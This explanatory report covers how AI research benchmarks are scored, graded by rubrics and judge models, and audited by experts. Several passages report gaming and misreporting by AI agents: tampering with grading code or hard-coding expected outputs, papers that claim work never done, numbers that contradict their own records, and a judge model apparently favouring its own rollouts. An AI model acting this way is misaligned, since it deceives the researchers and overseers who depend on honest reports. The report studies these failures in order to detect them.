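Combining scores from different problems is harder, because one problem may measure accuracy and another the error of a forecast. *ResearchGym* divides the agent's score by the score of the method that the original researchers published:

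normalised performance = agent's score / published method's score

A value of 1 means that the agent matched the researchers. The formula is simple, but it can make a useless result look good. Suppose the supplied baseline has an accuracy of 80% and the published method 84%. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.95. An alternative is to measure how much of the gap the agent closed, by dividing its improvement over the baseline by the published method's improvement:

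| Agent's accuracy | Ratio to the published method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 82% | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 86% | 1.02 | 1.5 |

The share of the gap is easier to interpret but can become very large if the gap is small. If the published method reached 80.5%, an agent with 82% would score 4, and this one problem could dominate an average over many problems. A benchmark author can prevent this by capping the score or by counting only how often the agent beats the published method. The ratio also has to be inverted for measures such as error, where lower is better.

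### REE and the expert solution

*REE* (Xuan, 2026), short for Research Entrance Exam, contains 100 open-ended problems from 23 scientific domains. Each problem comes from active research and has been reviewed by experts in the field. The agent receives a working starter solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. REE places the result on a common scale relative to an established expert solution, which the developers evaluated under comparable conditions. The final scoring uses hidden tests, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

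In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, with wins in all five of the benchmark's scientific areas. The other two agents, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, beat it on some problems. The gap between the top two is only five problems and could easily be chance. But chance can't explain why both won so often, because if their solutions had only been as good as the experts', noise in the tests would have led them to win on about half the problems.

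These percentages count wins regardless of margin, so an agent that barely beats the expert solution gets the same credit as one that halves its error. They also compare the agents with an established solution rather than with an expert at work. The people who developed that solution may have cared about other things, such as simplicity or reliability on unusual data, while the agent had 12 hours to improve one score. Both leading agents overtook the expert solutions within two hours on average, which suggests that many of these solutions were fairly easy to improve. A specialist with the same starter solution and the same 12 hours would probably be harder to beat.

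According to Xuan, the agents' best solutions mostly adapt or combine methods that the field already uses. A good deal of published research does the same, and it isn't easy. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks in simulated worlds, found that agents often named the relevant method before searching for anything. Nearly all of them looked up earlier work when told to, but their scores did not improve. The hard part was fitting a known method to the problem. The benchmark's developers chose tasks partly because agents struggled with them, so the finding may not hold for easier ones.

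### ResearchGym and the problem of visible scores

Results were very different in February 2026, when *ResearchGym* tested a GPT-5-based agent on five machine-learning papers. *ResearchGym* used a model and filters to narrow 1,387 candidate papers from major conferences to 90, then picked five by hand. It checked that the code contained no hints of the withheld methods, and temporarily put each method back to confirm that the setup could reproduce the published scores.

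The agent tried each task three times and beat the supplied baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. In that run, it also beat the method that the paper's researchers had published. It often failed to produce any valid result, and completed only 26.5% of the subtasks on average. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours, though runs could last up to 24.

The tasks explain some of the difference from REE, but newer agents also do much better on tasks built like ResearchGym's. FrontierCS 2 removes the main contribution from the code of published computer science papers and asks the agent to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Claude Opus 5.5 also matched or beat the human reference on all six tasks in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which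 are about building AI systems. The other ten agents had an average index of 0.60, against 1.25 for Claude Opus 5.5.

ResearchGym's agent could run the grading script at any time. This is useful for research, since people also check their progress, but it makes the final score weaker evidence. Suppose an agent writes 20 equally good versions of a program, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Reporting that score lets an agent improve its result just by making more versions.

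Hidden tests remove this advantage. The task author keeps some data back, lets the agent choose one version by its visible score, and then measures that version on the hidden data. In *OWE-Bench*, choosing the best of eight attempts by visible score achieved only about half the gain possible from choosing by hidden score. Telling agents to validate their work against the cases they already had didn't raise their hidden scores.

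An agent that can access the grading code might change it, or write the expected results directly into its output. ResearchGym uses a second agent to check the logs and file changes after each run for signs of either.

### What a supplied metric takes away

One objection to improvement tasks is that choosing what to measure is a large part of research. A biologist who wants a better model of a disease has to decide whether to judge it by its average error, its performance on rare cases or whether doctors could act on it. If the task statement supplies the metric, the agent never has to make that decision or notice if the metric is poor.

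The objection is correct, but it also applies to other checkable tasks. A reference answer requires the author to choose the quantity in advance, and it usually fixes more of the problem than a performance metric, which fixes only what counts as better. In the lattice task, the author chose the quantities, the lattice sizes and even the approximation.

Supporters of improvement tasks can reply that this freedom allows solutions nobody foresaw. An agent might use a method from another field, or one that the task's author thought hopeless, and would still get credit for the improvement. In the successful ResearchGym run, the agent beat the published method without being told what it was.

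Unforeseen solutions seem to be less common in practice than the format allows. Most of the best solutions in REE adapted or combined known methods. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated versions of real laboratories, compared successful runs with the route an expert had laid out. In one group of tasks, 10 of 74 successful runs supported a required finding partly with a different kind of experiment from the expert's, and in another group 6 of 30 did. More than a third of the agents' requests had no counterpart in the expert's route, but most of these were extra controls. Three agents independently designed a small pilot experiment to distinguish a clot in the sample from a missing reagent.

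A benchmark can fix the final metric and still let the agent choose some of what to measure. In DiscoverPhysics, the agent designs its own experiments but does not decide whether predicting particle paths is worth doing.

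## Grading with rubrics and judge models

A check on the final answer can misjudge the research even when it grades the answer correctly. It passes a lucky answer and fails a sound derivation with one slip at the end, as with FrontierScience's Olympiad questions. It also passes a paper that describes an experiment nobody ran if the final number is right.

Some benchmarks use rubrics to grade more than the final answer. FrontierScience's ten-point rubrics mainly give credit for the sound parts of an imperfect answer, while the rubrics in FrontierPhysics mainly serve to fail flawed work even when its numbers are right.

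Models often get the numbers right without meeting the rubric's essential criteria. In the November 2026 results from You and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the deterministic verifier, which checks the numbers, in 77 of its 168 rollouts, but only 46 of these also met every essential criterion. Gemini 4 Argon passed the verifier in 53 rollouts, and 14 of these met the criteria too. GPT-6.1 Terra passed the verifier in only 48 rollouts, but 24 of these met the criteria. Checking only the numbers would therefore have ranked Gemini 4 Argon above GPT-6.1 Terra, even though it had fewer overall passes.

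An answer with correct numbers can still be flawed in different ways. In a task on errors in quantum gates, GPT-6 Astra passed every numerical test, but in one rollout it attributed the result to an effect that its own data contradicted. In a task on quantum cryptography, it calculated the results correctly but left out what they meant for the security of the scheme. A wrong explanation is clearly a scientific failure. The physicist who wrote each task decides whether a missing discussion also counts as one, so the pass rate depends partly on how strict each physicist chose to be.

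### PaperBench's trees of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) is an influential early example of grading with detailed rubrics. It asks agents to replicate 20 papers from a major machine-learning conference by writing all the code from scratch. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree requires the agent to reproduce the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into single experiments and settings, down to leaves that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. One of each paper's original authors helped write its tree, which took several weeks, and the agents never see it.

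A judge model passes or fails each leaf of the rubric. Some leaves require code that looks correct, some require the code to have run, and some require a result that matches the paper's. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the weights reflect importance, not difficulty.

Suppose a paper has two results, with weights 3 and 1. Within the first result, writing the code has weight 1, running it has weight 1 and matching the published number has weight 2. An agent writes and runs the code for the first result but gets a different number, and it never starts on the second. It earns half the credit for the first result and none for the second, so its score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, although it has reproduced neither result.

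Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the main test, 21.0%. As in the example, this doesn't mean that it replicated a fifth of the papers, because a weighted average gives credit for partial progress, like the rewards in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. It also lets good work in one place make up for a serious fault in another. Starace and colleagues guard against one such fault, results typed in by hand, by rerunning the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading.

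### Blockers in FrontierPhysics

You and colleagues deal with serious faults by dividing the criteria into two kinds. They call the essential criteria blockers. Each of the other criteria gets a score s of 0 (absent or wrong), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met), and has a weight w from 1 to 10. If the verifier and every blocker pass, the score for the task is

S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (2(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

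Otherwise S = 0. In the Rydberg task, for example, knowing the type of phase transition is a blocker. The quality of the extrapolation to long chains has weight 8, and grounding the work in the literature has weight 2.

Suppose a task has three non-blocking criteria with weights 10, 5 and 5, and a submission scores 2, 1 and 0 on them. The weighted sum is 20 + 5 + 0 = 25 out of a possible 40, so S = 62.5. Failing one blocker would make S = 0, even with perfect scores on the other three criteria.

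In the first round of evaluation, GPT-6 Astra's 168 rollouts averaged 83.4% on the non-blocking criteria, but only 25 passed once the blockers and the verifier were applied. A plain average of the non-blocking criteria would have made the model look competent at physics, even though it usually failed.

The weights hardly affect the scores of rollouts that pass. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass rate of 27.4% and an average final score of 26.0, so its passing rollouts must have averaged about 95 out of 100. A task author with limited time should therefore spend it deciding which criteria are blockers, not whether a criterion deserves a weight of 5 or 6.

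### Into the Unknown's three gates

*Into the Unknown* (Lee et al.) counts a submission as valid only if it passes three gates. Under the main, strict rule, it must pass every item in each gate. The paper also reports a milder version that requires 90% of the items.

| Gate | What it checks | GPT-6 Astra, every item | GPT-6 Astra, 90% of items | All nine agents, every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
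| Integrity | Whether the paper's claims and numbers match the work done | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness | Whether the required files, records and analyses are there | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 135 |

None of the 135 submissions in 2026 was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. Yet GPT-6 Astra passed 97.77% of the integrity items and 83.62% of the direction-specific items. These two sets of items make up the other two gates.

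The reason is the same as for a long chain of steps, since a submission has to pass all the items at once. The table below gives the chance of that for rubrics of different lengths, if the items are independent:

| Number of items | Agent passes 97.77% of items | Agent passes 83.62% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 3% |
| 40 | 41% | 0.1% |

With 20 direction-specific items, an agent at GPT-6 Astra's level should average about 0.4 fully successful papers in 15 attempts. Failures usually cluster, which would raise that figure, but a count of zero is still unsurprising. The strict rule does not fully explain the zero, since most of GPT-6 Astra's papers missed the sufficiency gate even at 90%.

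This harsh rule is justified because the items are supposed to be necessary conditions, so a paper that fails one is not what the scientist asked for. An average would let an agent make up for a missed scientific target by filing its logs correctly. It would also understate the damage from dishonesty, since a reader who learns that one experiment never took place has to doubt the others too, even if the paper passed 98% of the integrity items.

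The argument is weaker for items that are merely desirable, such as whether the paper reads like a journal article or, in a question the scientist added, whether the figures have appropriate labels. In the task on reducing the number of random probes, full success means using a fifth as many. The scientist edited the specification so that using between a fifth and a half as many would earn partial credit instead of counting as a failure. But an item passes only if it gets its highest rating, so the main score gives no partial credit.

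The rule for combining criteria into a grade can matter more than anything in the submission. Suppose a paper has correct numbers and meets 19 of a rubric's 20 equally weighted criteria. Averaging the criteria gives it 95% whether it fails a ban on invented experiments or a requirement to label the axes. A task author would make only the ban a blocker, meaning that a paper that violates it fails regardless of its other scores.

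| Grading rule | The paper includes an invented experiment | The paper has an unlabelled axis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, as in PaperBench | 95% | 95% |
| Blockers, as in FrontierPhysics | 0 | 95% |
| Every item, as in Into the Unknown | Invalid | Invalid |

Only the rule with blockers treats the two faults differently, as most scientists would probably want. But it depends on the author foreseeing which faults are serious. Lee and colleagues avoid that prediction, and they also report item rates so that the benchmark can still separate the agents.

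### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Some of these integrity failures were serious. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 submissions and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, but only two submissions presented hard-coded results as if they were computed.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. These errors still make the paper wrong, but they probably come from poor record-keeping, and better record-keeping could fix them.

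A grader should therefore check where a number came from as well as whether it appears in the agent's files. An automatic search of the files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers, because the values were there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a deterministic program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78. It certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is not evidence of a mistake. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A grader could reasonably accept the claims the program certifies and send the rest to a judge model or a person.

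### When a rubric rewards the author's own route

The person who writes a rubric usually knows one route to the answer very well and can mistake a step on it for a requirement. This risk is greatest in exploration-oriented tasks, where the agent is supposed to choose the method.

A grading preference can be trivial. In a FrontierPhysics task on solid bodies moving in a fluid, the judge marked agents down for writing code before they had a detailed plan, although the task did not require one. A preference can also concern the science. In a task on secure communication with light, agents failed partly because their security assumptions differed from the task author's. The agents' assumptions may have been wrong for this system, but comparing them with a single reference makes it hard to distinguish a wrong assumption from a legitimate alternative.

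You and colleagues tested their rubrics on the physicists' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks. These averaged 96.2% on the criteria that applied to them. But blockers applied to the manuscripts for only 19 tasks, and the physicist's own work failed a blocker in three of those, including the secure-communication task. In another task, on how glass changes with age, the original paper earned only half the points, while a report supplied with the task earned 92%.

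The high average is also less reassuring because the same person wrote the paper and the rubric. If a criterion required the author's favourite method, the author's paper would always meet it. A better test would be to apply the rubric to a good paper in which another specialist solved the same problem differently.

One remedy is to name the property that matters and leave out the technique. In a task on models of atomic forces, Lee and colleagues' draft rubric asked whether the agent had kept a certain software setting, bzeroflag=1. The scientist replaced this with the physical condition the setting enforces, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so an agent can now meet the criterion with any software. Another item required support from the literature on one kind of model, and the same scientist widened it to accept work from physics, chemistry or applied mathematics. In a plasma task,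 the scientist changed a required "subsection" on computing costs to a "paragraph", so that a paper with the right content would not fail because of its headings.

Another remedy is to mark criteria that only reflect good taste as non-blockers, so that an unusual approach loses a few points but doesn't fail. Trial runs also help. You et al. require at least three before they accept a task, and a second physicist checks the runs for correct work that the grading rejected.

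A rubric can accept more methods, but its criteria should stay precise so that a judge doesn't have to guess what they mean. One specification in Into the Unknown asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. After the scientist's edits, the strongest result requires the new method to reach the old methods' final error with at most half as many measurements on at least four of the five functions. The agent can use any method, but two judges should now agree on whether it succeeded.

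### How often judges agree with experts

Even a good rubric gives unreliable grades if the judge applies it badly. Manual grading in PaperBench took tens of hours per paper, so Starace and colleagues used a judge model, o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission. They compared its grades with human grades for attempts at five papers. Averaged across papers, it agreed with the humans on 83% of the rubric's leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing.

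Misjudging one leaf in six distorts an average of about 400 leaves less than the error rate suggests, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. They don't cancel when every item has to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the items that a submission satisfies. A flawless submission graded on 50 items would then pass only 22% of the time. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by running the judge four times and passing an item if at least three runs pass it. If errors were independent across runs, the 3% would fall to about 0.5%, and the flawless submission would pass 77% of the time. But repeated runs don't help with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

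To compare their judge with experts, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists three anonymous agent-written papers for each research direction, in random order. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the judge's verdict matched.

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
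|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the research direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

(The percentages are averages across papers.) Agreement was highest on what the rubrics were written to measure. In one case from the last two rows, the judge credited a paper with comparing its method to many earlier ones. The scientist agreed that it did, but complained that the paper only summarised the earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method.

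The perfect agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the three agents' submissions passed the strict sufficiency gate, so a very harsh judge would also have matched the experts' criticisms. The study shows that the judge finds most of the faults that experts find, but not how often it reports faults that aren't there. Under an all-items rule, reporting false faults does more damage than missing real ones.

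A judge model can also give the same submission different grades on repeated runs. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single items, so its inconsistencies must have fallen more often on the items that decided the overall grade. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra because its overall grades were more consistent.

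### Judges that grade their own model family

GPT-6 Astra was therefore both the judge in Into the Unknown and the agent with the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a model from a different company, in a different harness but with the same prompt and rubrics. This judge passed twice as many submissions on integrity. But it ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so favouritism is unlikely to be the main reason for the ranking. Thirty submissions are too few to rule out a smaller effect, but the test is good evidence that the count of 114 integrity failures depends on the judge.

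FrontierPhysics provides a more direct test of favouritism. Its standard judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, and You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade the rollouts of two agents from the first round:

| Agent | Rollouts graded by both | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 168 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 166 | 37 | 44 |

Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own rollouts more leniently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Eight of them passed only with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and one passed only with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the judges had been equally strict, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though the numbers are small. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't lenient in general, since the two judges were about equally strict with GPT-6 Astra. Without expert grades for the nine disputed rollouts, it is also possible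 that GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict with a competing model's work.

A difference of seven rollouts matters because Claude Opus 5.5 finished ahead of GPT-6 Astra by the same number, 46 to 39. The standard judge belongs to the GPT family, so favouritism toward its own family can't explain that lead. A benchmark author can limit the problem by using judges from two companies and sending the cases on which they disagree to an expert. In this test, the expert would have read 14 of the 334 rollouts.

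### Judging without task-specific criteria

All these judges had detailed, task-specific criteria. Models seem to do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what makes research good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

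The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The models had to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Scores from other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other models were close to chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points.

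Some of the errors were systematic. The models' stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. Claude Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than chance. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved on those pairs by 17 points.

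The models had the same rubric as the researchers. It seems to have helped, since Claude Fable 5 scored 46% without it and 60% with it. But the rubric described good proposals in general and had no conditions specific to a project, such as which comparison the researcher must run.

The 60% is not directly comparable with the agreement rates in *Into the Unknown*, because a proposal has no results to check. Before discussion, the human researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, so the low scores are partly due to the difficulty of the question. They are still a good reason not to ask a judge model simply whether a piece of research is good.

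The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals, gave Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, either a standard prompt or a more severe one. The model caught 5.4% of the weak proposals with the standard prompt and 55.6% with the severe one. Part of the increase came from the model being harsher overall, since the share of sound proposals it accepted fell from 100% to 74.4%. But the average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so the severe prompt also improved its judgement somewhat. A benchmark that uses a judge model should therefore publish its exact prompt along with the scores.

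## Testing the benchmark before trusting it

A low score on a research benchmark can mean that the model did poor research, but it can also mean that the answer key is wrong, the task statement is ambiguous, or the grader rejected good work. Benchmark designers can't tell which from the score alone, so they have to test their tasks before using them to test models.

### The checks in order

1. An independent expert solves the task, or at least reviews it.
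2. Several agents attempt it, preferably with models from different companies.
3. The task's author reads the failed rollouts and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault.
4. The benchmark's developers correct the errors they have confirmed in the statement, the answer key or the grading.
5. They repeat or regrade every run that a correction could have affected, for all models.

The expert's check works best if the expert reads the problem statement alone first. Someone who follows a worked solution can easily miss that the statement omits a convention, because the solution supplies it. In part of their physics benchmark audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues therefore asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. FrontierScience's reviewers read the question, answer and explanation together, which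 is quicker but makes such gaps harder to notice.

Agents find problems that experts miss, because they try readings and methods that the author never considered. During review, You et al. often found tolerances that rejected a correct physical model and instructions that agents misunderstood. Agents can also find mistakes in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), it also flagged some of the human answers as wrong, and several contributors then found small mistakes in their own work.

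Software can choose which questions in a large set an expert should read. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes statistics that flag suspicious questions. If a single ability explains most of the scores, as the method assumes, a question that weak models answer correctly and strong models fail is probably flawed. The method is less useful for research benchmarks, where a few dozen tasks may include many that no model has passed.

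Reading only the failures also makes the corrections one-sided. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, it passes and nobody checks the answer. Auditors should therefore read a random sample of the passes too.

### Nine wrong failures in FrontierPhysics

You et al. asked each task's author to read GPT-6 Astra's three rollouts and explain where and why the agent had failed. The benchmark's reviewers then checked these reports against the agent's records and output files.

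Of the 168 rollouts, 25 had passed. The audit found nine more that should have passed. Eight had failed because of a fault in the task's design, and one because the judge model misapplied a sound rubric. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. These nine rollouts were only 6% of the 143 recorded failures, but more than a quarter of the corrected total of 34 passes. When most attempts fail, even a low rate of false negatives can distort the pass rate considerably.

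Some of the faults had nothing to do with physics. In a task on the electronic structure of lattices, correct code crashed because the task specified too large a grid. In a task on lithium and graphene, text-recognition software dropped the minus sign from an energy that the agent had printed correctly. The faults also clustered in certain tasks, with the reviewers labelling all three rollouts as false negatives in each of two tasks, one on optical tweezers and one on two-phase flow.

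The developers repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected rollouts. GPT-6 Astra, at the same reasoning effort, then passed 33 of 168 (19.6%), close to the manual count.

Other models benefited from the repairs, but nobody audited their rollouts by hand. You et al. chose GPT-6 Astra for the audit partly because it worked as a single agent, and task authors find it hard to read records of an agent delegating work to others. If a verifier wrongly rejected a sound method that Claude Opus 5.5 used but GPT-6 Astra never tried, that false negative would still be in the results.

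All nine corrections raised the score. This may be because there were few wrong passes, but asking authors to explain failures also makes wrong failures easier to find. You et al. were particularly worried that contributors might make a task look difficult by writing a verifier or rubric that even a correct human solution would fail.

### What the authors' own papers can test

Grading the physicists' own manuscripts is a way to look for such rubrics. The manuscripts averaged 96.2%, which means most of the rubrics don't demand things the original research lacked.

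Of the three manuscripts that failed a blocker, one was for the optical-tweezer task. GPT-6 Astra's three rollouts on that task were also labelled false negatives, so the manuscript test had flagged a task with a real problem. Another was for a task on the spectra of a chain of interacting spins. That manuscript failed the only blocker that applied to it, but GPT-6 Astra passed all three times. A manuscript written for a journal may leave out something the task requires, so a failure doesn't prove that the rubric is wrong.

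A task can be faulty even if its manuscript scores highly. The manuscripts for the two-phase flow task, the lattice task and a task on designing an ion trap all scored 100%, but the audit labelled at least one rollout of each task as a false negative. Grading a finished manuscript can't reveal an ambiguous instruction, a verifier tolerance that is too tight or a grid that is too large for the computer.

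A score of 100% for the authors can't show that the grading rejects bad work, since a rubric that gave everyone full marks would produce the same score. To test whether the grading catches bad work, a benchmark author could plant a serious error in a good manuscript and see whether the judge finds it.

### The re-grading of six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks in September 2026. Faculty members and graduate researchers checked questions in their own subfields. Each question was text-only and was supposed to have one definite final answer.

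Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises. UGPhysics has undergraduate problems, PHYBench goes up to olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has advanced problems. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, and CritPt. The researchers used random samples of 100 questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, and the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions.

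Testing a benchmark can reveal three kinds of error. A benchmark error is a defective question or reference answer. A grader error occurs when the grader rejects a correct answer even though the question and reference answer are sound. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions kept |
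|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 49 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 54 |

Of the 308 errors, 194 (63%) were in the benchmarks, 95 (31%) were in the grading and 19 (6%) were the model's. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers and repaired them where they could. For the other four, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and removed the defective ones.

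The scores below are average percentages of correct answers before and after the corrections:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
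| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

PHYBench's grader shows how a bad comparison rule can change the ranking of models. It counts the edits needed to turn one formula into another. For the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the model got no credit. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and afterwards they were level. Part of the original gap presumably came from differences in how the models write square roots.

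Some of the wrong reference answers would have failed a simple check. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The reference answer was −√2, but 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be either. The correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The question's author made an arithmetic error in the last line.

A CritPt challenge required the ground-state energy of a honeycomb-shaped magnet to three decimal places but didn't specify whether the spins were Pauli matrices or half that size. Because the energy depends on products of two spins, the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The expert fixed the question by writing out the energy formula.

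The reviewers didn't always agree on what caused a failure. In the four benchmarks where they checked only failures, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those, the first two disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was wrong, so the model wasn't at fault either way. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 had been model errors, in addition to the 12 in the final count, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%, so these disagreements don't change the main result. However, the reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

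### How far to trust the corrected scores

Removing questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not they were defective. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 47.3% on HLE-Physics corresponds to about 96 of 202 questions, and 96 of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The corrected score was 78.7%, so removing the 86 questions can account for the whole rise. The correction is right if the experts were right about those questions. But they did not look for defects in the questions that the model had passed, and some of those answer keys may be wrong too.

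CritPt's much larger rise has a different explanation. Before the experts repaired anything, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they audited, compared with 32.3% on all 70 in the official test. Leaving out 14 challenges can't explain the gap, because even if every official success had been among the 56 audited challenges, the official score on those would have been only 40%.

Ansari and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with tools, whereas Artificial Analysis ran the official test without a harness. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the re-grading and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so tools don't explain the whole increase. Leaving out the unaudited challenges and the two unrepairable ones could account for only about five of those 37 points. The rest must come mainly from the repairs, the new answer keys and the different grader.

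It is hard to know which answer key to believe. The official CritPt solutions are secret, so the auditors derived their own, with one reviewer per challenge. Reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, but one who relied on a model might have copied its mistake into the new key and then marked that mistake correct. CritPt's developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by comparing the two sets of answers.

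A separate audit makes the higher score more believable. Ansari and colleagues report that experts working for Anthropic corrected 31 CritPt statements and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra did no better than 32% on CritPt, yet a month later the same model solved 98% of the research-level problems in Raju's TheoPhysEval. The problems and tools differ, but a gap that large would be surprising if both scores were accurate. The official CritPt scores are probably much too low, although the corrected 87.5% is uncertain by more than the usual sampling error. GPT-5's official scores from September 2025 may be too low for the same reasons.

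The closest CritPt's developers have come to replying is releasing a revised version, CritPt v2. Models attempt it with a code tool in an offline environment, which removes one of the differences between the official test and the re-grading. Humanity's Last Exam also has a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis now uses in its overall index.

Errors are also common in benchmarks outside physics. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, yet a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In an earlier audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

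### Selecting questions that models fail

Benchmark authors often test draft questions on current models and keep the ones the models fail. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but it biases the scores against the models used as the filter. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the drafts, independently of each other. If the authors remove every question the first model solved, its recorded score on the remaining questions is 0%, while the second model still scores 60%. The real effect is smaller, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models and a second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

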